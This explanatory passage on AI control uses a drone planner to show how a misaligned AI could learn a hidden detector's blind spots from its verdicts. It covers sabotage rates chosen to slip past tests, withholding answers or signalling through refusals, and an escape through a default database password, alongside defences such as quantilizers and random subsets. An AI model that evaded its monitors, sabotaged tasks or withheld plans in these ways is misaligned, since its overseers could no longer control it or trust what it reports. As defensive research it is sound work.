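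Suppose the designers train the drone's detector on a secret random selection of records, and any given dangerous route has a 1% chance of getting past the resulting detector. After three verdicts, the planner's next dangerous route has at most an 8% chance of getting past. After six verdicts the limit is 64%, and after seven the theorem gives no useful limit. These limits assume that the planner learns as much as possible from every verdict. In the earlier retry calculation, the planner learned nothing from the verdicts but still had a 63% chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts.

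Verdicts reveal less if alarms are rare. If operators withdraw the planner at its second alarm, a planner still in use after 100 proposals has received one of 101 possible sequences of verdicts: no alarms, or a single alarm in one of 100 places. With a miss rate of 0.01%, its next dangerous route has at most about a 1% chance of getting past the detector. If the operators tolerate two alarms, there are 5,051 possible sequences and the limit rises to 51%. If they tolerate any number of alarms, there is no guarantee after 14 verdicts. SparseValidate, a procedure in the 2015 paper, uses the same principle: it answers yes-or-no questions about a hidden data set but stops after a fixed number of failures.

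Designers can also make the detector's verdicts harder to infer. Suppose the drone lands at random on 10% of the flights that raise no alarm. If the planner proposes only harmless routes, 14.5% of flights end in a landing, and only about a third of those landings follow an alarm. On average, each outcome then carries about 0.15 bits of information about the verdict instead of 0.29. But the random landings prevent nearly a tenth of deliveries.

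### How often a test set can be reused

The same research estimates how many questions can be answered using a hidden test set before the answers become misleading. Suppose an analyst uses *n* random examples to estimate averages for a whole population. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the number that can be answered accurately grows exponentially with *n*. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the answers are exact averages over the examples, the number grows only in proportion to *n*.

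Adding independent random noise to each answer raises the limit to roughly *n*². For 1,000 examples, the limit would rise from about a thousand questions to about a million, although constants and logarithmic factors make the practical numbers much lower. The technique comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics so that no single record noticeably affects the results. An analyst who can't detect the influence of individual records can't easily fit a question to the quirks of those records. Other methods can answer exponentially many adaptive questions, but they take impractically long on data with many attributes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can go much beyond *n*².

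The 2015 paper avoids this limit for an analyst who only wants to check results. Its reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, compares the average on the analyst's own training data with the average on the hidden set. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a slightly random threshold, it returns the hidden average with added noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The analyst can then ask a number of questions exponential in *n*, as long as fewer than about *n*² of them reveal a discrepancy. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats this cap on bad hypotheses as a limitation.

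Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training data. Its measured accuracy on the hidden set was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

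The experiment used much looser settings than the proof allows. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, answers accurate to within 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 17 million hidden examples.

These numbers are an unreliable guide to how long an anomaly detector will last, because a detector differs from a hidden test set. The theory assumes that the hidden examples are a random sample, so their errors are initially unrelated to the analyst's questions. A detector, however, may be wrong from the start about the plans that score highest, especially if it learned from the same records as the planner. Replacing an overused test set with a fresh sample restores its accuracy, but a new detector trained on similar records may make the same mistakes as the old one.

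The analyst is also estimating averages, which change little if a few examples are misleading, whereas a planner needs to get only one dangerous plan past the detector. Thresholdout detects overfitting by comparing two sets of data, but a detector that misses a dangerous plan raises no alarm, so the operators may not know that the planner has started to exploit it. When noise raises the detector's threshold, it also lets through some dangerous plans that a fixed threshold would have stopped.

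### Random checks

A random check needs much less secrecy. Designers can publish how the detector works and how often it runs, as long as nobody can predict which plans it will examine. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who can gain by breaking a rule.

In the version studied by Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, a citizen gains *g* from a crime and loses *L* if an inspector catches it. If the inspector checks with probability *q*, the crime is worth on average

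(1 − *q*)*g* + *q*(*g* − *L*) = *g* − *qL*

Obeying the law is worth 0, so breaking it is worse if *qL* > *g*, where *q* is the probability of inspection, *L* is the loss on being caught, and *g* is the gain from the crime.

Suppose the drone's planner values a safe route at 100, a dangerous shortcut at 105 and a landing at 0. The gain from the shortcut is 5 and the loss on being caught is 105, so a perfect detector deters the planner if it checks more than 4.8% of routes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds the possibility that an inspection misses the offender. If the detector catches only 30% of the shortcuts it checks, it has to check 15.9% of routes. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe routes it checks, the safe route is worth less to the planner and the required rate rises to 18.9%. A detector that catches fewer than 4.8% of the shortcuts it checks can't deter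 the planner even if it checks every route.

A larger penalty allows fewer checks. If the operators respond to a dangerous route by also cancelling the next ten deliveries, together worth 1,000 points, the loss is 1,105 points and a perfect detector needs to check only 0.45% of routes. But the added penalty deters only a planner that values those later deliveries.

The inspector must also keep to the announced rate. If inspectors check only when they expect it to be worthwhile, the game has an equilibrium in which the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for catching a criminal. With a cost of 1 and a reward of 20, 5% of citizens offend however severe the penalty, because a harsher penalty leads inspectors to check less often. Ishikawa and Fontanari found that severe penalties suppress crime in simulations of finite populations whose members copy more successful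 neighbours, but designers can avoid the problem more directly by committing to a rate beforehand. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). This commitment is easier for a machine than for a police force, because a random number generator can trigger checks without anyone weighing the cost each time.

### Checks that run out

Randomly timed checks stop deterring a planner once the planner knows that none remain. In von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the number of days, and the other player can count them. Suppose there is one inspection in ten days, and the penalty for being caught equals the reward for getting away with a violation. The inspector's best schedule is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/11. If the inspection remains unused, the probability rises to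 1/10 on the second day, 1/3 on the ninth and 1 on the tenth.

If the inspector commits to this schedule, the other player obeys until no inspections remain, then breaks the rule. The schedule therefore only delays the violation, unless the inspection falls on the last day. Designers can avoid this by deciding at random, independently for each plan, whether to check it, so that a check today doesn't make one tomorrow less likely.

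Random checks also do nothing about accidental selection, because the risk of being caught doesn't affect the choices of a planner whose score doesn't depend on alarms. If the detector checks only 10% of plans in the million-candidate example, such a planner's dangerous flights take place about 90% of the time, compared with about 1% when the detector checks every plan. Random checks therefore make more sense as an addition to a detector that examines every plan than as a replacement for it.

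### Hiding which tasks are tests

Designers can use a similar kind of uncertainty before deployment by mixing tests with tasks that look real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a case in which designers can't punish a misaligned AI. They can only test it and keep it from knowing or remembering whether a task is a test. Enough tests will either expose the AI or make it behave well to avoid exposure.

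Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give a numerical example. A coding assistant faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant gains one point whenever it sabotages a real task and nothing from honest work. If it can't distinguish tests from real tasks, it must choose a single probability *s* of sabotage, and its expected gain is

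(1 − *s*)^1000 × 10,000*s*

The best choice is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten real tasks on average.

In their model, whether the assistant sabotages anything also depends on how much it has to lose. If honest work is worth more than 1/1,001 of a point per task to it, its best choice is never to sabotage anything, because it would lose 10,000 tasks' worth of honest work if exposed. With ten tests instead of 1,000, the threshold rises to 1/11 of a point.

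This protection can fail if the assistant can be certain that some real tasks aren't tests. It may then behave perfectly whenever it is uncertain and misbehave only on those tasks. In that case, adding tests neither exposes it nor limits the damage. Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their simple models too literally. For example, an assistant might cause harm in a way evaluators can't recognise, and no number of hidden tests would reveal it.

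### Whether a planner would guess

A very capable planner might infer that a hidden detector exists even if no details of the particular system leaked, because people have written about such checks for years and sensible designers would be likely to install one. In *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, Stenseke (2025) argues that discussing the control problem openly could help a misaligned AI counter the methods discussed, and could also make humanity look threatening to an AI. He finds it inconclusive whether researchers should therefore adopt a policy of silence.

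*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, an online essay, proposes withholding documents about AI systems and the strategies for overseeing them from the training data. It accepts that an AI might work out much of this information from the rest of the internet, but argues that it almost certainly couldn't derive it from scratch. Withholding the documents may also make the AI less capable.

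The two sides are partly talking about different secrets. A planner could guess from general knowledge that a detector exists, but it wouldn't know from this which dangerous plans the detector misses. Kaggle's contestants all knew about the hidden test set, but they still needed scores to fit their models to it. So designers should probably assume that a capable planner will suspect a check, and rely on secrecy only for details such as the detector's training records and exact threshold. A planner that has seen similar records may be able to partly predict even these details.

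It is also uncertain whether tests can remain indistinguishable from reality. Kovařík and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. More capable systems may notice subtler clues, but they could also help make tests more realistic. Some people expect realistic tests to remain feasible, while others think testing will become useless against a superintelligent system and create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence far from conclusive.

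### Objections to secrecy

If only a small team knows how a hidden detector works, nobody else can point out that its records omit night flights or that its threshold is too loose. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a safety plan is bad if it depends on nobody criticising it on the internet. This objection applies most strongly to hiding the whole design, because reviewers lose much less when the team withholds only the exact threshold.

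Secrecy may also keep information from the people who should be supervising the planner but not from the planner itself. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* compares secret AGI training to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from the United States Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The essay favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and outside scientists can criticise the case for their safety, but developers still protect the systems' weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) from terrorists.

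Secrecy can also reduce trust within an organisation. Operators who don't know about a detector may mistake the landings it triggers for a fault and disable it. Customers whose parcels come back without explanation can't tell whether the drone avoided an accident or the company is hiding poor performance. A regulator has little reason to believe a claimed miss rate that nobody outside the company can test. A design that is safe only while the detector stays hidden from the planner conflicts with Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, which would allow secrecy only as a backup.

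Designers can reduce these drawbacks by publishing the method and hiding only a few details, as cryptographers publish a cipher and hide the key. They could let independent auditors test the detector under confidentiality and publish its overall error rates. Detailed audit results would have to stay out of the planner's training data, because they would reveal more about the detector's mistakes than its alarms do. A random check is easier to audit because its rules can be entirely public, and the designers can release past draws without helping the planner predict the next one.

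## Limiting the search itself

Designers can weaken the planner's search, which secrecy, random checks and additional detectors leave unrestricted, so that it is less likely to return a plan the detector has misjudged. One way is to let the planner consider fewer plans. In the worked example, a planner with a thousand candidates chose a dangerous plan only 0.4% of the time. But a capable planner may reason directly to an extreme plan without listing many others, in which case capping the number of candidates has little effect.

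### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some trusted way of choosing, such as a person's. It ranks the plans by score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

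Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of plan *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its cost, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. The cost can't be negative. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction *q* of the probability and scales up what remains by 1/*q*, so it chooses *a* with a probability of at most γ(*a*)/*q*. Its expected cost is therefore at most

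Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The sum on the right is the expected cost under the base distribution. The proof holds however cost relates to score, so even if every harmful plan lies in the top fraction, the expected cost reaches the limit but does not exceed it.

In the worked example, suppose the base distribution is uniform over the candidate plans that raise no alarm. About one in 95,000 of those plans is dangerous.

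| Plans drawn from | Limit on the chance of danger | Actual chance of danger | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unflagged plans | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.0 |
| Top 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.8 |
| Top 1% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 2.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.4 |
| Top 0.01% | 11% | 2.5% | 4.0 |
| Best of a million | None | 29% | 5.0 |

With a million candidates, the top 1% contains about 9,500 unflagged plans, of which seven or eight are dangerous. The quantilizer is equally likely to pick any of these plans, so its chance of picking a dangerous one is about 0.08%. With a billion candidates, there are a thousand times as many safe and dangerous plans in the top 1%, so that chance stays the same, but a planner that takes the best plan chooses a dangerous one 99% of the time.

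An engineer's spot checks also become useful again. Finding almost no dangerous plans in a random sample of unflagged ones revealed little about what a maximizer would choose. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, however, chooses a dangerous plan at most 100 times as often as random drawing does. To be 95% confident that it does so at most 1% of the time, the engineer would need about 30,000 random draws with no dangerous plan.

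However, a quantilizer leaves most of the planner's search ability unused. A program that draws 100 unflagged plans and keeps the best has the same 0.1% limit on the chance of choosing a dangerous plan, because 100 draws are at most 100 times as likely as one draw to include a dangerous plan. Its average score is 2.5, nearly as good as the quantilizer's 2.7. If a task needs a plan that only one draw in a million would produce, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will almost never find it.

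### Choosing how hard to search

*When to use quantilization*, an essay on LessWrong, restates two further results of Taylor's. First, any strategy's guarantee depends on the most it multiplies any single plan's probability relative to the base distribution. Second, if designers cap that multiple, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score the cap allows.

The essay adds that a planner can lose the guarantee even if it subtracts an anomaly measure from the score as a penalty for unusual plans and then maximizes the total. Such a planner still tends to settle on one fixed plan, and the score may leave out that plan's harm.

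Designers who know the average hidden cost of the base distribution can choose *q* by subtracting the worst possible cost from the average score. If a dangerous flight does *H* points of harm, the worked example guarantees an average result of at least

average score of the top fraction − *H*/(94,906*q*)

With *H* = 1,000, drawing from about the top 3% gives the best guarantee, 1.9 points. With *H* = 10,000, drawing from about the top 20% is best, and the guarantee falls to 0.9 points. Bakshi and Bose tested a rule for search strength on robots, and it also made the search gentler when the possible error was larger.

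The essay expresses doubt that this picture fits every task. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer might do harm by making some rare benefit less common, and only imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known maximum, taking the best plan may be better than using a quantilizer. The essay leaves open whether a quantilizer suits any important real task, a question to be settled mainly by experiment.

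If designers believe the danger is concentrated among the very highest scores, they could discard the top 0.1% of plans as well as the bottom 99%. In the worked example, this cuts the chance of danger from 0.08% to 0.03% and lowers the average score by less than 0.1. According to a reply to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, this works for single decisions if most of the risk of disaster comes from such extreme cases. The formal guarantee gets slightly weaker because each remaining plan becomes a little more likely.

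### Where the base distribution comes from

The bound limits danger only relative to the base distribution, so a quantilizer with a risky base distribution can still be risky. If the base distribution comes from drone pilots who take a dangerous route once in 200 flights, the bound at *q* = 0.01 guarantees only that the quantilizer will take one at most 50% of the time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another online essay, says designers should be able to sample from the base distribution many times without getting a bad result. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution for a complex task, so the natural alternative is to train a model on records of what people do.

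A model trained to imitate people may give some probability to actions that those people would always refuse, a problem Cohen, Bengio and colleagues described. A quantilizer that samples from the model can make those actions up to 1/*q* times as likely.

A good base distribution can rule out strange solutions without anyone having to list them. MIRI's example is an AI told to reduce cancer rates, which might do so by giving people some other fatal illness. If people would almost never do this, a quantilizer will seldom choose it, however well it scores. The same reasoning counters the objection that a system that accepts any good-enough plan might build a maximizer to do the job. If building one has a base probability of one in 100,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will build one at most 0.1% of the time.

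### Many decisions

A limit of 0.1% per decision gives little protection to a drone that flies all year. At the actual rate of 0.08%, the chance of at least one dangerous flight in 1,000 is about 55%. Raising *q* helps, but even drawing unflagged plans at random would leave about a 1% chance of at least one dangerous flight over 1,000 decisions.

The bound can fail much more badly when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose one in 100 ordinary routes drains the battery unusually hard. One such flight is harmless, but ten in a row ruin the battery. A person choosing routes independently would pick ten hard routes in a row with a probability of 1 in 10^20. If the hard routes happen to score highest, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% takes one every time, and the drone falls after the tenth flight. The bound of 100 for one decision becomes 100^10 for ten. MIRI acknowledges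 that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

Drawing from the top 1% of whole ten-flight sequences would restore the original bound, so the ruinous sequence would have a probability of at most 1 in 10^18. But the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations a planner may face. SatisfIA, a research project on AI designs that don't maximize, concludes that naive quantilization over complete policies soon becomes intractable. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes with a finite number of states and represents the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward. Like an ordinary optimal policy, the resulting policy needs only the current state to choose an action. The battery failure could be modeled this way only if the states recorded the battery's wear.

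SatisfIA's own approach gives the planner a target to hit on average. At each step, the planner picks one action that would fall short of the target and one that would exceed it, then chooses between them at random. It sets the odds so that the expected total equals the target, provided its model of the world is correct and the target is achievable.

A plan can meet a target for an average and still be unsafe. The researchers point out that a planner told to restore the Earth's earlier average temperature could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Targets are still useful because many policies can usually meet them, which leaves room to choose among those policies by other criteria, such as how much they change the world.

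### A randomly chosen subset

A quantilizer protects people only if the planner draws at random. A planner with its own goals might instead pick the plan in the top 1% that suits it best. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a limit meant to work even with an extremely powerful and untrustworthy planner.

The designers first define a set *S* of plans that are good enough. A subset *D* of these plans is dangerous. The designers can't recognize the dangerous plans, but they assume that *D* is far smaller than *S*. They choose a random subset *R* of all possible plans and accept a plan only if it belongs to both *S* and *R*. A suitable *R* is small enough that it probably contains no dangerous plan, but large enough that it probably contains one that is good enough.

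To choose the subset *R*, the designers randomly pick a hash function, a formula that assigns every plan a number from 0 to *m* − 1. *R* consists of the plans numbered 0. The function must be picked so that each plan is equally likely to get any of the numbers, and so that the numbers of any two plans are independent. Specifying the function takes few random bits, and anyone can quickly check whether a plan is in *R*.

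Fischer proves two claims, where |*D*| and |*S*| are the numbers of plans in the sets:

- The chance that *R* contains a dangerous plan is at most |*D*|/*m*. Each dangerous plan has a 1/*m* chance of being in *R*, and the chance that at least one is there can't exceed the sum.
- *R* contains about |*S*|/*m* acceptable plans, and the chance that it contains none is less than *m*/|*S*|. This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average.

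He therefore requires |*D*| ≪ *m* < |*S*|, although the second limit is small only if *m* is also well below |*S*|. Suppose 10,000 of 10^12 acceptable plans are dangerous, and *m* is 10^8. Then the chance that a dangerous plan gets through is at most 1 in 10,000, the chance that no acceptable plan gets through is below 1 in 10,000, and about 10,000 acceptable plans remain for the planner to find.

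An anomaly detector wrongly passes the same plans each time, so a strong search can settle on one of them. But whether a plan is in *R* doesn't depend on any of its features, so the planner can't make a dangerous plan more likely to be in *R* by making it look ordinary. If *R* contains no dangerous plans, even a perfect search of *R* won't find one.

In the worked example, suppose the acceptable plans are the top 1% of unflagged plans among a million candidates. That gives about 9,500 plans, of which seven or eight are dangerous. With *m* = 950, about ten acceptable plans remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 0.8%. A quantilizer drawing from the same 9,500 plans has a 0.08% chance of picking a dangerous one. The 0.8% limit is ten times higher because an untrustworthy planner may choose whichever of the ten it likes. In an answer to readers' questions, Fischer notes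 that as *m* rises towards |*S*|, only about one random acceptable plan is left, and the method approximates a quantilizer.

The count of dangerous plans has to include trivial variations. If the planner can rewrite each of 10,000 dangerous plans in a million ways that make no practical difference, |*D*| is 10^10, and *m* = 10^8 offers no protection. If harmless plans can vary as freely, the designers could raise *m* by the same factor. Otherwise, they should require plans in a standard form.

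### When no answer comes

The main practical difficulty is choosing *m*, because nobody can count the plans in *D* or *S*. Fischer suggests estimating |*S*| from similar, easier problems with known solutions. He thinks |*D*| will be so much smaller that many values of *m* would work.

If the planner reports that it found nothing, the designers may be tempted to lower *m* and ask again. The planner might be unable to find an acceptable plan, or it might be withholding one until the requirement is loose enough to allow a dangerous plan. In the example with 10^12 acceptable plans, *R* should contain about 10,000 of them, so it would be suspicious if a strong planner reported finding none. If the designers lower *m* to 10,000, *R* will contain about one dangerous plan on average.

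Fischer suggests comparing several planners, or retraining one that withholds answers. This fails if every sufficiently capable planner independently withholds answers. One reader thought the designers should stop using a planner that did this, but they would first have to detect the withholding.

Another reader pointed out that even a refusal carries information, because the planner can send one bit per question by choosing whether to answer. The reader wondered whether a planner could take over the world with a kilobyte sent this way. Fischer agreed this was a danger, and thought it could be worse if people were tricked into asking many questions or relaxing the requirement too far. He calls the arrangement a measure of last resort and would prefer that nobody build such a planner.

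### Whether dangerous answers are rare

Fischer assumes that a plan is dangerous only if something selected it for a goal that conflicts with the designers'. Highly selected plans must be rare, so dangerous ones should be too. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, disagreed in the comments, arguing that many plans are dangerous because of what they leave out and that computer systems are normally insecure.

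In his example, a team asks an AI for dozens of versions of a plan to cure cancer, inspects each one and finds nothing suspicious. But every version includes a database that still has its default password. Strangers copy the AI from it overnight, remove its safety training and use it for their own purposes. The AI never schemed to escape. It had no reason to think about passwords, because they had nothing to do with curing cancer. If nearly every acceptable plan has the flaw, nearly every plan in a random subset has it too.

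Fischer replied that removing the hostile planner would still be extremely useful. Designers would then face ordinary accidents and human hackers, which he expected to be much easier to handle, for example by keeping the AI's computer off the internet. Gwern answered that people had already connected language models to the internet, despite earlier assumptions that nobody would. He added that if unsafe options are common, a single hostile choice between two respectable databases could make an escape nearly certain. Another commenter objected that this overstates the planner's power. If two plans remain in the subset, the planner can choose between them, but it can't decide which detail distinguishes them. Fischer agreed.

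Their disagreement depends largely on how ambitious the task is. Fischer accepts that his method suits only goals that most good-enough plans can achieve without dangerous side effects. Another commenter thought the method looked very useful for smaller tasks, but doubted that actions big enough to change the world's course meet this condition, since most of them involve technology that could be used to take over the world.

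In the worked example, the assumption can fail quickly as the standard rises. About 0.4% of unflagged plans that score above 3 are dangerous. The share rises to 5% for plans that score above 4, 46% for those above 5 and 94% for those above 6. If the designers accept only plans that score above 6, most plans in a random subset of the acceptable ones will be dangerous, and a quantilizer that draws from the same plans will be no less likely to pick a dangerous one.

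### An agent that defers to a mentor

A planner can also limit itself by acting alone only when it can predict the results, and otherwise handing over the decision. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent of this kind. The agent has a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, that can choose actions for it.

The agent gives a weight to each of many models of how the world works, and updates the weights as it observes more. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest.

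Suppose the drone has two main models of the city, with weights of 90% and 8%, and several minor ones. A shortcut is worth 0.9 under the first model and 0 under the others, while the usual route is worth 0.7 under all of them. An ordinary planner takes the shortcut, which has an expected value of 0.81. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent must count both main models, so the shortcut's worst case is 0 and the agent takes the usual route. With β = 0.85, it would count only the first model and take the shortcut.

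Pessimism alone would keep the agent from learning much, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. At each step, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor's behaviour, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would obtain. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its best worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that for any event *E* that has never happened, the agent will probably never be the one to cause it for the first time. The probability is at least

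1 − (1 − β)/*w_E*

The proof relies on a model, with initial weight *w_E*, that matches the real world exactly until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds a better action or defers. Here, a model that differs from the true one only in untested cases makes the agent cautious, whereas in Cohen and colleagues' later argument about imitators, such a model let the planner misbehave.

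The result doesn't require anyone to define *E* or recognize it when it happens. It covers catastrophes that begin with an ordinary-looking plan, which an anomaly detector could easily miss. It also weakens the agent's motive to tamper with a detector. If nobody has ever disabled the detector, the agent's worst-case estimate of the value of disabling it is, with high probability, zero.

The assumptions are demanding. The models the agent considers must include the true model of the world and a correct model of the mentor. A program must be able to determine from the agent's history and current action whether *E* is happening, within the same time and memory limits as the agent's models. Real rewards must stay above some small positive value, and people must trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe.

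The agent may also need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 1%, and the version that predicts disaster after *E* has a millionth of that weight. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, β must be at least 1 − 10^−10, so the agent has to consider nearly every model it can imagine. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period would help by raising the true model's weight, but it wouldn't change the ratio between the two models' weights.

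The agent avoids harmless novelty for the same reason. Delivering to a new street and crashing into a new building are both unprecedented, and the agent can't tell in advance which unprecedented events are acceptable. Before doing something new, it has to wait for the mentor to do it first or for enough evidence to accumulate.

Over time, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, although one earns twice as much reward, and the agent learns to favour the better one. But these results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. The full agent is also intractable to compute unless its set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

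### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to a check that rejects individual actions. The paper compares the check to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the average may be low even when the correct member predicts harm. If it always follows the most worried member, it can't underestimate the danger, but that member's theory may be absurd. The paper therefore takes each theory's plausibility into account.

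For each proposed action, the check multiplies each theory's probability, given the data so far, by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It then takes the theory with the largest product and rejects the action if that theory's predicted probability of harm exceeds a set limit.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and they predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 50%. The weighted average prediction is 3.1%, so a check that used the average with a 5% limit would allow the action. The cautious check multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.07%, 0.5% and 2.5%, so the check uses the third theory's prediction of 50% and rejects the action. If more data changed the theories' probabilities to 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%, the first theory would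 have the largest product, and the check would use its prediction of 0.1% and allow the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough independent observations from a fixed source, the cautious estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm. By then the true theory is the most probable one, so any theory with a larger product of probability and predicted harm must predict at least as much harm. The bound then holds for every action the check might evaluate, so a planner can't defeat it by searching more widely or retrying after a rejection.

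The result requires the true theory to be among those considered and to start with a probability above zero. The theories must also make different predictions about the data the system collects. If two theories make the same predictions for every kind of flight in the records and differ only on a new kind of route, no amount of such data will show which is right. A strong planner is likely to propose such routes. If the true theory isn't in the set, the check will settle on the closest available theories, which may underestimate the harm.

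The designers can't tell from the theorem when they have enough data, either. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for observations that depend on one another, as a planner's observations usually do. These bounds hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally makes them less precise.

The check may also reject many safe actions. If an action's true probability of harm is 0.01%, any theory with a probability above 0.01% that predicts certain harm will block it. The system must therefore gather enough evidence to make every such theory extremely improbable before it can approve very safe actions. Computing every theory's exact probability is impractical for complex systems, and an approximation might miss the one theory that correctly predicts disaster.

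The check still depends on a correct account of harm. Bengio and colleagues don't require developers to write down a safety rule, but their method needs data about harm, and they leave the source of that data to future work. They describe how an agent might reach unusual states in which harm has occurred but the system records that it hasn't. A planner that gains when its actions are approved would then have a reason to seek out those states.
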